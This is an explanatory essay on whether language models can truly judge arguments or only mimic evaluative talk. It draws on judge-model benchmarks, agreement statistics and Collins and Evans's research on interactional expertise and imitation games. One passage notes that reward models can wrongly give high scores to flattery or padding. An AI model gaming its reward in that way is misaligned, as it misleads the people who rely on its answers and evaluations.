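# Can fluency in talk about arguments amount to the ability to judge them?

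## What is the claim, and what would count against it?

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. People now use them to assess work as well as to write it: they ask a model to grade an essay, to referee a paper, to pick the better of two answers. Some critics hold that a system built this way can reproduce how people talk when they assess things and still be unable to assess anything. A small case shows the difference. Take this argument:

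> Whatever never forgets could one day turn against the people who made it. Some AI systems never forget. So some AI systems could one day turn against the people who made them.

One reader objects:

> The argument raises important concerns, but it oversimplifies memory and motivation. Perfect recall does not entail hostility. An archivist with a flawless memory could serve her institution faithfully all her life, so the conclusion does not follow.

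Another writes:

> ok but a backup disk in a drawer never forgets either?? and a disk cant turn on anybody. so not "whatever". its about what the thing can DO and theres nothing about that in here

The polished critique is wrong. A faithful archivist shows that something with a perfect memory need not turn on anyone, and the argument requires only that it could. The sentence about complexities names none. The scruffy critique, on the other hand, gives a counterexample to the opening premise, and without that premise nothing follows. (AI systems may still be dangerous. This argument just gives no reason to think so.)

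The example is adapted from one in the scoring guide for *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), a collection of critiques marked by human experts. Raters who follow the guide give little credit to a critique of something the author never claimed. They treat a phrase like "nuanced complexities" as adding nothing unless the writer names the complexities, and they ignore how confident the writer sounds. The quality of the writing still affects the score, and a perfect refutation buried in waffle and errors may get only half marks.

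Logic settles the case of the backup disk, but Cooper and colleagues are mostly interested in what they call conceptual questions, such as whether people have free will. Nobody has an answer key or an agreed method for these questions, though arguments can still make progress on them. Cooper and colleagues hold that critiques of such arguments can still be right or wrong, because arguments are easier to assess than conclusions. Suppose someone defends utilitarianism only for cases with finite amounts of welfare. An objection about infinite welfare is then close to irrelevant, and people can see that whatever they think of utilitarianism.

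The dispute matters in practice because much of the thinking about risks from advanced AI is of this kind. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) point out that many tasks in reducing those risks can't be checked by experiment or proof, so people have to rely on argument. They also expect that once models do this work at expert level, AI output in the area might far exceed what people produce unaided. If the models can't tell a sound argument from a well-written one, much of that output will be persuasive but worthless.

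### How a language model learns

In the first stage of training, the developer feeds text to a network, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the network's numerical weights so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The text usually runs to trillions of words, according to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). The resulting model is good at continuing text but bad at answering questions. When asked for the capital of France, it may respond by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, since quiz questions usually come in lists, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training. The training text presumably includes referee reports, book reviews, teachers' comments and a great many quarrels. All of this can be called evaluative discourse,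 which is what people say and write when they assess work, including the reasons they give.

Then come human ratings. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Asking people about every answer would cost too much, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices, and adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In the usual set-up, if the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that people prefer A is

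P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that only the difference between the scores matters, so raters don't need to keep to a consistent absolute scale. But the reward model is itself a model, and it can wrongly give high scores to flattery or padding.

Developers also train models on tasks where a program can check the outcome, such as maths problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes its reasoning models as "trained to reason through reinforcement learning", the general name for training by reward.

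Models also train on checkable tasks, which weakens the critics' premise that they learn from talk alone. A program that crashes has failed whatever anyone thinks of it, and the model learns from the failure. How much this helps models assess arguments is a separate question. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and Imperial College London, covers seven tasks built from research papers, peer reviews and grant proposals, including writing rebuttals. Even leading models with strong general reasoning struggled, but training aimed at scientific argument improved the models substantially. The shortfall therefore looks more like a gap in their training than a limit on what models can learn.

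Such gaps are usually hard to close because checking takes too much work. Running code takes little effort, but finding out whether a research proposal is any good means doing the research. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a compromise for proposals about training language models. One model predicts how much each proposal would help, and its predictions serve as the reward for another model. The researchers occasionally run some of the real experiments to correct the predictor. The predictor thus learns to evaluate proposals partly from experimental results rather than from anyone's review.

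### The claim as an argument

Akhil Bhardwaj, a management scholar at the University of Bath, puts the critics' case with some heat. AI tools, writes Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review*, "can mimic the surface features of a referee's report" but have no understanding. Much of what they produce is regurgitated training material, on this view, and they have no stake in whether a finding is true. That is several complaints at once. The reasoning that most of them share goes roughly like this:

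1. Language models learn to assess arguments from evaluative discourse.
2. Evaluative discourse does not carry evaluative competence, meaning the ability to tell better work from worse reliably, for reasons that bear on its quality, including in new cases.
3. A learner cannot get more out of its training than the training material carries.
4. So language models can reproduce evaluative discourse but cannot have evaluative competence.

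The checkable tasks show that premise 1 is at best partly true of current models. A defender can narrow the premise to the questions at issue, which nobody can check, and say that what a model learns from debugging code does not carry over to them. This is reasonable, but the premise then rests on an empirical bet about how skills transfer rather than on principle.

Premise 3 is slippery, because everything depends on what "carries" means. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy: inferring that a model can only predict tokens because its developers trained it to predict tokens. The objective that shaped a system is not a full description of what the system does. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained models only on text where subject and verb stand side by side. The models still got the agreement right in new sentences with many words in between.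 One can insist that the adjacent examples "carried" the general rule. But then reviews and critiques might carry evaluative competence in the same sense, and premise 2 needs a defence it has not had. (Grammar is also a good deal more regular than judgement, so the experiment only shows that the inference from training to limits is unsafe.)

Because the conclusion contains the word "cannot", a single model that clearly judged arguments well would refute it, while any number of models that judge badly would leave open whether a better one could judge well. But it is hard to tell from a model's performance whether it judges well. Philosophers and psychologists distinguish performance, what a system does on a task, from competence, the underlying ability. A model can perform well for the wrong reasons, and it can fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability, such as a confusing instruction.

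### Four versions

People who make the claim mean at least four different things by it, and evidence that refutes one may not count against the others.

Some people mean that talk cannot transmit the skill, which I will call the transmission version of the claim. On this view, a good referee relies on tacit knowledge, which practitioners use but have not written down and perhaps could not, and people acquire it by doing the work. If so, someone who had only ever talked with physicists, and never done any physics, should be unable to judge physics. Sociologists have studied such people and call what they have interactional expertise. The transmission version would be weakened if a learner with access only to talk gave verdicts on new work that agreed with the experts'. Current models are not the best subjects for this test because they have also learned from checkable tasks. A human outsider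 has not had that training, but does have a lifetime of other experience.

In the surface-cue version of the claim, a critic may accept that models often agree with experts but attribute the agreement to surface cues, which are features like length or a confident tone that went with quality in past examples but are not themselves quality. Cooper and colleagues worry about this in their own dataset. The long critiques they wrote are almost always strong and have a recognisable style, while model-written ones are disproportionately weak, and they suspect that a model could score well by using the difference. More agreement of the same sort would not count against this version, but a judge whose verdicts changed with the reasoning and not with the wording would.

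A critic could accept that too and still hold that a model that learns from human verdicts can only echo them. If this means that models only repeat their training text, it is false. Millière and Buckner point to studies showing that models produce text that appears nowhere in their training material and that their capacity to memorise is limited. The more serious objection is that a model that has learned to predict human verdicts will repeat the errors in them, and its agreement with experts will still look excellent. Refuting this requires cases where a model was right and the human verdict was wrong, and something other than human opinion to settle who was right.

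The last version, the no-judgement version, holds that even correct verdicts are not judgement. Bhardwaj says that human reviewers can be questioned and persuaded, and that somebody has to answer for a verdict. What would count against this version depends on what its defender thinks is missing. If a real judge is someone who gives way to good objections and holds out against bad ones, experimenters can test for that behaviour. If a stake in the truth is missing, no record of verdicts could count against the view, however long and good, and whether judging requires a stake is a matter for argument. Someone could also hold this version and still use models as judges, just as people use thermometers that have no stake in the temperature.

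### Measuring agreement and consistency

A judge model is a language model that someone has asked to rate, rank or grade work. The obvious way to test one is to let experts assess the same items and count the matches, but a raw count is too generous. Suppose a journal's editors reject eight papers in ten. A program that rejects everything will agree with them 80 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is

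κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the agreement observed and p_e the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each party uses each verdict. For the program that rejects everything both are 0.8, and kappa is zero.

The correction makes a large difference. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human experts' preferences. The model with the highest kappa chose the same answer as the humans 85 per cent of the time, and its kappa was 0.51. Some of the gap may come from ties, which the 85 per cent leaves out. Experts also disagree with one another, so even a perfect judge could not agree fully with their ratings. Cooper and colleagues estimate this ceiling at roughly 85 out of 100 for their ratings of arguments.

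All of this assumes that one knows who the experts are. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, proposed a measure that does without them and without correct answers. A competent judge, they reasoned, discriminates, which means giving different responses to different items, and is consistent, which means treating similar items alike. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio divides one by the other:

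CWS = variation between different items / variation on repeats of the same item.

"Variation" here means the mean square, which is the sum of squared deviations divided by the number of deviations that are free to vary. Someone who picks marks at random will score around 1 if there are many items.

Two invented raters, Ines and Tom, each give four critiques a mark out of ten, then mark the same critiques again a month later without recognising them.

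| Critique | Ines, both marks | Tom, both marks |
|---|---|---|
| A (the soundest) | 9, 7 | 1, 2 |
| B | 5, 7 | 4, 3 |
| C | 4, 2 | 6, 7 |
| D (the worst) | 0, 2 | 9, 8 |

Ines's average marks for the four critiques are 8, 6, 3 and 1. Their squared deviations from the overall average of 4.5 add up to 29. We double this to 58 because each critique has two marks, then divide by three (one fewer than the number of critiques) to get 19.3. Each of her eight marks lies one point from the average of its pair, so the squares of these deviations add up to 8. Dividing by four, one for each pair, gives 2. Her ratio is 19.3 / 2, or about 9.7.

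Tom's averages are 1.5, 3.5, 6.5 and 8.5, which are spread as widely as hers, so the top of his ratio is also 19.3. But each of his marks is only half a point from its pair's average. Eight squares of 0.25 add up to 2, and a quarter of that gives 0.5 for the bottom of the ratio. His ratio is therefore about 38.7, four times hers.

Tom ranks the critiques in exactly the wrong order. He may be judging them by the polish of their prose, which he is very good at noticing, and A is the least polished of the four and D the most. His ratio can still be high because the formula doesn't take into account how good the critiques are. Weiss and Shanteau present discrimination and consistency as necessary for expertise, and Tom's case shows why they are not sufficient. A low ratio is evidence against a judge's expertise, but a high one does little more than rule out guesswork.

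Even a low ratio may not mean poor judgment. In Weiss and Shanteau's own two studies, the index separated experts from non-experts. But in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in weather scenarios. The groups' ratios did not differ significantly, and flight experience made no difference either. The pilots may have judged no better than the geography students, but it seems at least as likely that they knew something the ratio did not measure.

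Some real judge models behave like Tom. Norman and colleagues found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly and yet favoured an answer for its position in the pair. Averaged over both orders, an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time, but Qwen chose one of them about 69 per cent of the time. The near-perfect repetition reveals very little, because the researchers ran every model at a setting that removes most of the randomness from its output. To be useful, a repeat has to change something that ought not to matter, such as the order of the answers.

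A test can also require consistency across different questions, which is harder to achieve than repeating an answer. Cooper and colleagues include a benchmark of this kind. They might ask a model for the probability of A and, in a separate conversation, for the probability of A and B together, which should never be higher. A model could still pass such a test with a thoroughly mistaken set of beliefs.

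### Reasons, wording and later outcomes

An experimenter who wants to find out what a verdict depends on has to alter the arguments being judged. She can put the same reasoning into worse prose, or keep the prose and break one step of the reasoning, and see which change affects the mark. If Tom were the subject, the worse prose would greatly change the marks he gives, and the broken step would hardly affect them.

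An experiment at Google DeepMind shows why agreement and consistency cannot replace this kind of test. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026, *Consistency Is Not Validity*) hoped that a model that argues better would also judge better. They took 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to verify that in each one no course of action could satisfy both duties. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight answers to each prompt, compared them in pairs for quality of argument, and learned from the winners.

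Before training, the small model was already a respectable judge of arguments. The researchers tested it on 15,000 pairs of short arguments with human quality ratings. Among the pairs where it chose the same argument in either order, it agreed with the humans' preference 78.5 per cent of the time, and 93 per cent where that preference was strongest. Training also made its moral verdicts steadier. On difficult dilemmas outside the training set, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3 per cent of cases before training and 6.6 per cent afterwards.

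The moral judgement behind the model's verdicts did not improve. In everyday conflicts, it sided with whoever was telling the story 44 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent before. It accepted the user's framing of a problem more often, and its accuracy at choosing a fable's moral from five options fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent. The clearest change was in its prose, which used "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often.

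Someone who held the surface-cue version would have predicted something close to this, at least for a small model. Another result hints that size matters. The researchers also tested a much larger Gemma model as a judge, without training it this way. Its overall preferences lined up most often with its own verdicts on logic, whereas the small model's lined up with its verdicts on rhetoric.

The remaining test is to compare judgments with results that come later. For example, a referee doubts a proof and a computer later checks every step, or a panel ranks some proposals and somebody then runs the experiments. Only this test can show that a judge was right when the experts were wrong, so whether the echo version is true depends on cases like these. The model could not have seen these cases in training if the test is to be fair, because otherwise it may succeed from memory alone.

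Conceptual questions, by definition, never get settled, so we have to rely on a model's record on questions that do. How good a substitute this is depends on whether spotting a bad step in a proof takes the same skill as spotting one in an argument about free will. Nobody has established whether it does, for models or for people.

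## Can people learn to judge a field by talking with its experts?

Testing the transmission version of the claim requires an outsider who has only talked with a field's experts, and the sociologist Harry Collins comes close. By 2016 he had spent more than forty years among the physicists who look for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from events such as colliding black holes. For about ten of those years he went to most of their conferences and emailed them continually. He never built apparatus, did their calculations or helped write their papers. Yet he recalls in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (Collins 2016) that by the late 1990s he could talk physics with them fluently and in technical detail.

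Collins named this ability interactional expertise and developed a theory of it with Robert Evans, a colleague at Cardiff University. An interactional expert speaks a field's specialist language without being able to do its work. Someone who can do the work has contributory expertise and normally speaks the language as well. The early paper *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) places the ability between facts that people can state and bodily skills such as riding a bicycle.

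### Madeleine and the talking lion

The idea predates its name and came partly out of a dispute about computers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that computers could not act intelligently because they have no bodies. On his view, people know what a chair is partly because their knees bend the right way and they spend their days writing and going to lectures. Doug Lenat, an AI pioneer, answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in a 1985 book. She had been almost totally disabled from birth but, by Sacks's account, she spoke with complete fluency. If she could learn the language with so little use of her body, then learning it could not require a body that works in the usual way.

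Collins sided with Lenat about Madeleine but not about computers, which he thought could not be intelligent because nobody could bring them up in a society. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) trace their theory to his explanation of her case. A society of lions would not talk about chairs as we do, because lions do not sit on them. But a lion cub that could hold a conversation and grew up among people would learn to recognise chairs as it learned to speak, despite the shape of its legs. Not every speaker has to sit on chairs, but some people must, or there would be no talk of chairs to learn.

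Language and practice are inseparable for a group, but an individual can learn the language without the practice. Collins and Evans call this the separation principle. Peter Winch, the philosopher who most influenced Collins, gave the example of surgeons, whose scrubbing before an operation makes no sense without the idea of a germ. That idea would in turn mean little in a society where nobody did anything about germs. But most people understand germs well enough without ever having scrubbed for surgery.

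Madeleine's case is weak evidence. Collins and Evans admit that Sacks is not a reliable source for this purpose, because he was writing about something else. They rely more on Collins's own experience among the physicists.

### An argument about noise

In 2000 Collins had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to detect gravitational waves with instruments whose arms are four kilometres long. Collins took the side of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist. Spero thought the team needed to learn more about noise, the stray disturbances that can hide a signal, from its 40-metre prototype before building the big machines. Barish's answer looked decisive. He said that the team could already account for nearly all the noise in the prototype, that an instrument a hundred times as long would be far more sensitive at the same level of noise, and that the rest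 was engineering.

In the annotated transcript, Collins breaks off here and invites readers to work out what he will say next. Those who have followed the physics will probably feel that they understand it, but he tells them that if they can't continue the argument, they have less interactional expertise than he has. Collins next asked whether the prototype had been running with power recycling, which builds up the light inside the instrument. It had not, and the big machines would need it, so he asked whether there could be noise that appeared only with power recycling. "Of course," said Barish, who added that this would be technical noise, tedious to remove but not fundamental.

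Collins had found a weak point in an expert's argument, which takes more than vocabulary. He was arguing from Spero's case, though, so it is hard to say how much of the credit is his, and the exchange doesn't settle who was right about the noise. He did less well when he later tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself. He ended up in another heated argument with the physicists, and Collins and Evans call the attempt "futile". He seems to have been better at following and pressing the physicists' arguments than at building new ones.

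### What people pick up in conversation

In *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) summarise the stages of immersion from Collins and Evans's earlier work. The newcomer starts by interviewing people, moves on to discussing things with them, and ends up in ordinary conversation. At some point the experts begin to take the newcomer's critical comments seriously. Later they want to know what the newcomer has heard, because someone who talks to everybody can tell one group what another is thinking. This takes months or years, and Collins had been doing it intensively for nearly a decade when he took a formal test of his fluency.

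Much of what passes in these conversations is tacit knowledge. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015), in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*, use a division that Collins had drawn between three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but for some reason haven't, such as the trick that makes a textbook problem come out. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people get it by taking part in the group's life. It includes a sense of which questions matter and what would count as answering them. Collins has suggested that he would be better at picking out a relevant problem in gravitational-wave physics than a graduate student who had mastered the textbook methods but was still new to the community, though perhaps no better at picking out a solution. (He is hardly a neutral judge of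 this.)

Talk can also convey knowledge of physical things. Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, describe unexplained noise in TAMA, a smaller detector in Tokyo. Many physicists blamed stray light bouncing off the inside of the laser beam's tube. Collins's host in Tokyo told him that this was wrong, because one could knock or shake the tube without affecting the output. When LIGO's project manager, Gary Sanders, repeated the stray-light explanation at a conference in Kyoto, Collins talked him out of it, even though Sanders had certainly not shaken the tube and Collins can't remember whether he had done so himself.

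Sanders might have learned the same thing from a paper, so the story doesn't show why anyone needs to talk. Collins and Evans give other reasons. One is that you can't tell from a journal how its readers regard the papers in it. According to Collins, specialists ignore some published papers that look like the others, and an outsider can't tell which. He calls what a persistent reader of journals learns without contact with the people who write them "primary source knowledge". Another reason is that speaking a specialist language is a skill, which people acquire by using it among fluent speakers. A third is that scientists may reveal more in speech than they mean to. When Collins studied laser builders in the 1970s, he found some who felt obliged to let competitors look at their working lasers but were very careful about what they said.

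Interactional expertise should also fade when an outsider loses touch with the people who do the work. Those people bring new experience into the field's language, so without them the outsider will go on speaking it as it used to be, and perhaps distort it. Collins and Evans call interactional expertise parasitic for this reason, but add that the idea still needs testing.

### The strong interactional hypothesis

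According to what Collins and Evans call the strong interactional hypothesis, someone with only interactional expertise can in principle become so fluent in the language of a field that no test conducted purely in language could distinguish them from a practitioner. As an extreme example, Collins argues that a person who has been blind and in a wheelchair from birth could come to understand tennis as well as a lifelong player just by talking with tennis players at length.

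The words "in principle" matter because the hypothesis is about the most that anyone could reach, and few outsiders get ten years of conversation. Collins and Evans present it as a bold conjecture in the sense of the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that science advances by making risky claims and trying to refute them. They have since softened it a little, because some conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops. The claim may therefore hold only for people whose limitations began after birth.

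The hypothesis is about fluency, but Collins and Evans also claim that an understanding gained through talk can be as good as the practitioners' own "when it comes to making technical judgements". *Virtual diversity* (Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo, 2024), a later statement of the theory, is slightly more cautious. It says that fluency brings enough understanding to make sound judgements and to coordinate different people's work, but not to do the work.

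The claim that contradicts the transmission version is the one about judgement, and evidence of fluency only partly supports it. A person could sound exactly like a physicist by repeating the opinions that physicists usually give. Questions that test judgement would have to present the person with new cases, as Barish's answer did with Collins.

Collins also did not think that his understanding gave him a say in how to build LIGO. Barish had to act on his own judgement and answer for it, whereas "nothing turns on what I think", as Collins put it. He was describing their different positions, not admitting that he had understood less. A defender of the no-judgement version could accept all of this.

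### Managers and referees

Collins thinks that most specialists are in much the same position as he was among the physicists. A large physics project divides its work among many crafts, and each person learns one or two of them. Someone who designs the suspension for a mirror has to coordinate with people whose jobs they could not do, which would be impossible if people could understand only what they had done themselves. So a novice who joins the project learns to practise one craft and to talk about the rest, and an outsider who practises none lacks only that one craft.

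Managers show this most clearly, since they have to choose between technologies they don't work on, and choose well enough to keep the respect of those who do. Francis Halzen directed the building of IceCube, a neutrino detector made from a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice. He is a theoretician with no special skill in making instruments, and he told Collins he had never been to the South Pole. He often visited the laboratory in Wisconsin where engineers were building the components, but he went to talk to them, not because he needed to be near the equipment.

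Peer review works in a similar way. Referees have rarely done the exact kind of work that a paper reports, and neither have members of the committees that decide which research to fund. Collins sat in on some of these committees, including high-level meetings at the US National Science Foundation, and found that people talked rather than doing experiments or calculations. At most, they reported the results of other people's calculations.

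These cases make it hard to believe that people can judge only the kind of work they have done themselves. They are weaker evidence that people can judge work without any practical experience. Halzen is a physicist, and the typical referee has published research on a related topic. Perhaps learning one craft by practicing it allows a person to understand talk about others. Collins and Evans are unsure whether to credit technical managers with interactional expertise or with experience from another field. Also, institutions' reliance on referees does not show that referees judge well.

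### Does it take a body?

Neither Dreyfus nor the philosopher Evan Selinger ever accepted Collins's reading of Madeleine. They pointed out that she did have a body, with a front and a back, and thought this made her fluency possible. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, say that Collins misunderstands embodiment and that he stretches his category too far by putting activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators on the same footing. Collins (2004), in *The trouble with Madeleine*, addresses the charge that he treats the body as the sum of its parts, as if one could take away the eyes and the limbs and see what was left.

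The dispute was mainly about how to explain the facts. *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007) is a four-part exchange, which Selinger opened by calling Collins's evidence on learning through language valuable. Selinger's own explanation was that people extrapolate. In this account, Madeleine had felt hunger, warmth and affection, and could use these to understand experiences she had never had.

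Collins and Evans later accepted this for the sake of argument and asked where the extrapolation would stop. Madeleine understood other people's lives and had opinions about them, most of which she could only have got from conversation. If being fed and carried gave her enough bodily experience for that, what would have prevented her from learning gravitational-wave physics by talking enough with physicists?

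This reply is convincing about people, because everyone has some bodily experience to start from, but it supports Lenat much less. If a learner needs at least a little bodily experience before other people's talk means anything, Madeleine's case leaves open whether a computer could learn what she learned, because she had that experience and a computer without sensors does not.

### Does it take practice?

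Ribeiro, who had written his doctorate under Collins and Evans and then spent a year working with Dreyfus, raised a more practical objection. In 2016 he and Lima argued in *The value of practice* that deep understanding always rests on practice. They held that how well someone understands a practice depends on whether they have only talked with practitioners, have also seen the work ("physical contiguity"), or have done it themselves.

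Some of their cases came from the training of industrial workers. Trainees found it helpful to visit their future workplace, and translators said that getting close to the work had helped them learn its language. Collins had visited detectors all over the world, so he had not learned from talk alone either. Their verdict on "pure" interactional expertise, learned without any such contact, was, as quoted by Collins and Evans, "There is no empirical evidence – not a single example".

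Collins and Evans answer that Ribeiro and Lima have confused what is efficient with what is necessary. They agree that seeing the work helps. But nobody designed the training to test how far talk alone could take people, so it can't show that talk alone would have failed. They also doubt that seeing a detector teaches anyone much. A visitor to one of the big sites would see miles of concrete covers, steel tubes wrapped in yellow insulation, and a control room full of displays, most of which Collins doesn't understand. The visits gave him access to people and something to chat about.

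The two sides also disagreed about imitation games, in which a judge questions a real member of a group and a pretender and tries to tell them apart. Colour-blind judges are good at catching people who pretend to be colour-blind. Ribeiro and Lima attribute this to the judges' own experience of moving between the colour-blind and colour-sighted worlds. For example, colour-blind people know that others wrongly think they read traffic lights by the position of the lamps, and they can base a question on that mistake. But as Collins and Evans reply, knowing what other people wrongly believe about you is knowledge of their world, and colour-blind people got it by talking with them.

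Collins and Evans take their best evidence from a game in which people blind since early childhood passed as sighted far more often than sighted people passed as blind. They concede that the experiment was imperfect. A perfect one may be impossible, because anyone who fails may have had too little conversation and anyone who passes may have learned from more than conversation. That is awkward for a conjecture in Popper's spirit, which is supposed to be open to refutation.

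Although Collins did not learn from talk alone, his case still counts against the transmission version, the view that people acquire judgement by doing the work. He saw the detectors and ate with the physicists, but he did not do physics. If seeing the apparatus helped him, a learner may need to see the world that the talk is about, which is a weaker requirement than having to work in it. People easily meet that requirement, but a system that learns only from text does not.

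### Who counts as an interactional expert?

Other critics like the concept and want more people to qualify. Plaisance and Kennedy would return to an early definition, on which an interactional expert knows enough to "interact interestingly" with practitioners. They object to using an imitation game as the test of expertise, because it rewards people for sounding like everyone else. Their main example is the activists who learned the language of AIDS research in the United States. Medical researchers assumed that a drug had to be shown to be safe before anyone could justify prescribing it. The activists replied that for patients with a fatal disease and no effective treatment, a drug with bad side effects might be less harmful than no drug, and the researchers changed how they tested drugs. Plaisance and Kennedy suspect that these activists would have failed an imitation game, partly because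 they were so critical of the medical establishment.

If so, the game would miss some of the most useful judges. The activists were valuable because they disagreed with the experts about an assumption the experts had not thought hard enough about. A learner who had only learned to pass as one of the researchers would have repeated that assumption.

Collins and Evans reply that they never required anyone to pass. They want a definition that can also exclude people, such as the parents who saw signs of autism in a child soon after the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccination and became convinced that the vaccine was to blame. These parents had thought hard about the matter and had a great deal at stake. But they had not spent time among the specialists, and could not tell which persuasive-looking papers the specialists had good reason to ignore. Collins and Evans would judge whether someone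 has interactional expertise by asking how long the person has spent talking with the field's core researchers, what kinds of question would give them away in an imitation game, and whether they know without being told which publications are credible.

The parents and the activists both cared a great deal, and both had personal experience that the scientists lacked. On Collins and Evans's account the activists had also learned the language, and this made their objections worth hearing. (Steven Epstein, who wrote the history of the activists, thinks that it mattered less to their success than Collins and Evans suppose.)

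### What about a learner that can only read?

In *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, Goddiksen finds the distinction between the two fruitful but says that Collins and Evans have used it inconsistently and left it needlessly vague. Goddiksen's most relevant proposal here is that people might get at least a basic form of interactional expertise by reading "primary sources only".

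Reyes-Galindo and Duarte reject this, but they concede that students go through a phase with little contact with leading experts, and that what they learn then lets them follow some of the experts' talk. They also accept that a persistent reader can acquire relational tacit knowledge, and that even the physicist's intuition for solving problems at a blackboard could in theory be learned without a community. They say only collective tacit knowledge requires immersion, so people who only read will be much more likely to misjudge which papers are relevant and which are out of date. At least one case supports them. Evans, who knew a lot about gravitational-wave physics but had not lived among the physicists, failed the imitation game that Collins passed.

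Part of this is true by definition, because Reyes-Galindo and Duarte describe collective tacit knowledge as the kind that people acquire through immersion. We need evidence to know how much good judgement depends on such knowledge. It may matter a great deal for deciding whether a research problem is worth pursuing, and very little for noticing that an argument's second step does not follow from its first.

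According to Collins and Evans's theory, never having run an experiment does not prevent a language model from judging experiments, so the theory does not support critics who rest their case on that lack of experience. But it does imply that having only read about a field is a serious handicap. Such a model would probably explain methods well and handle textbook problems, but have trouble knowing which papers specialists ignore and which questions they have stopped asking. It should also fall behind unless someone keeps supplying it with the field's current talk.

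How serious the handicap is depends on why conversation matters. If it matters because specialists say things they don't write down, recordings and transcripts would supply some of what is missing. Collins's argument with Barish, for example, is now a text that anyone can read. If it matters because people become fluent by speaking and being corrected by those who know better, no number of transcripts will be enough. Collins and Evans had little reason to separate these explanations, since people who join a community get the talk and the correction together. Researchers could study the difference by adapting the challenge that Collins set his readers. They could take an unpublished argument between specialists, stop it just before the key reply, and see whether a learner that has only read about the field can supply that reply.

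## What did the imitation-game experiments show?

Collins's word alone could not establish that he talked like a physicist, so he and Evans adapted a test from a Victorian parlour game. A judge put written questions to two hidden players, say a woman and a man pretending to be a woman, and had to work out which was which. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the pretender with a computer, in what became the Turing test, but Collins and Evans went back to using a person.

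### How a game works

Three people sit at linked computers and cannot see one another. The judge and one respondent belong to the same group, for example sighted people. The other respondent is not a member but answers as if he were. The judge makes up a question, both respondents type an answer, and she reads the answers side by side. Usually after six to eight questions, she says which respondent is the real member, how sure she is and why. The researchers sometimes show the transcript to more judges later.

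They then turn the verdicts into an identification ratio. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, give the formula as

IR = (right − wrong) / (right + wrong + undecided).

In their version, a judge who chooses the lowest of four levels of confidence counts as undecided. The ratio is 1 if every judge is right and close to 0 if they are all guessing. With ten judges, it is 0 if all of them are undecided, and also if five are right and five are wrong.

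A ratio near zero is hard to interpret on its own. Blind people might pass as sighted because they understand the sighted world very well, because the judges asked weak questions, or because typed answers reveal too little. So the researchers also run the game in reverse, with sighted people pretending to be blind and blind people judging them. Blind people have listened to sighted people all their lives, while most sighted people have had little contact with blind people. Collins and Evans's theory therefore predicts that judges will have to guess when the pretender is blind (the chance condition) but will catch the pretender who is sighted (the identify condition). If judges catch the sighted pretenders, typed answers must reveal something.

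### Colour, pitch and sight

Collins and Evans began these experiments in 2004 with colour blindness and perfect pitch, which is the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison. In remarks quoted on the Anecdote blog, Collins explained that they chose colour-blind people because such people have spent their whole lives among others who talk about colour. People with perfect pitch are in a similar position, since hardly anyone around them has it. In 2007 the team tested people who had been blind from a very early age. Collins and Evans say they did not really believe their own strong hypothesis and were looking for the point at which it failed, but to their surprise it held up even with the blind participants.

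Collins's slides for the Cardiff School of Social Sciences give these identification ratios:

| Subject | Pretender has lived among the judge's group | Pretender has not |
|---|---|---|
| Colour blindness | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Perfect pitch | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Blindness | 0.13 | 0.86 |

The blindness ratios come from 14 verdicts on sighted pretenders, with 12 more right answers than wrong, and 56 verdicts on blind pretenders, with 7 more right than wrong. A difference that large is very unlikely to be luck if the verdicts are independent, but they may not be. Some people took more than one role in these games, and when several judges read the same transcript, 56 verdicts can come from far fewer than 56 pretenders.

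In one transcript in the slides, a judge asked two respondents about Hawk-Eye, the camera system that rules on close line calls in tennis, and whether a human could see that a ball was a millimetre out. Four people later read the answers. Two thought the first respondent was the blind one, and one of these could not believe that a sighted person would say Hawk-Eye did not really alter the viewing. The other two chose the second respondent, who struck one of them as oddly unfamiliar with Hawk-Eye for someone who watched Wimbledon.

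The ratios for men and women are a useful check, because each sex has spent a lot of time listening to the other. The theory predicts little difference between the two conditions, and the slides report 0.10 and 0.16, which is well within the range of chance. In the late 1980s, before he had the theory, Collins tried and failed to show that women were better than men at catching men who pretended to be women.

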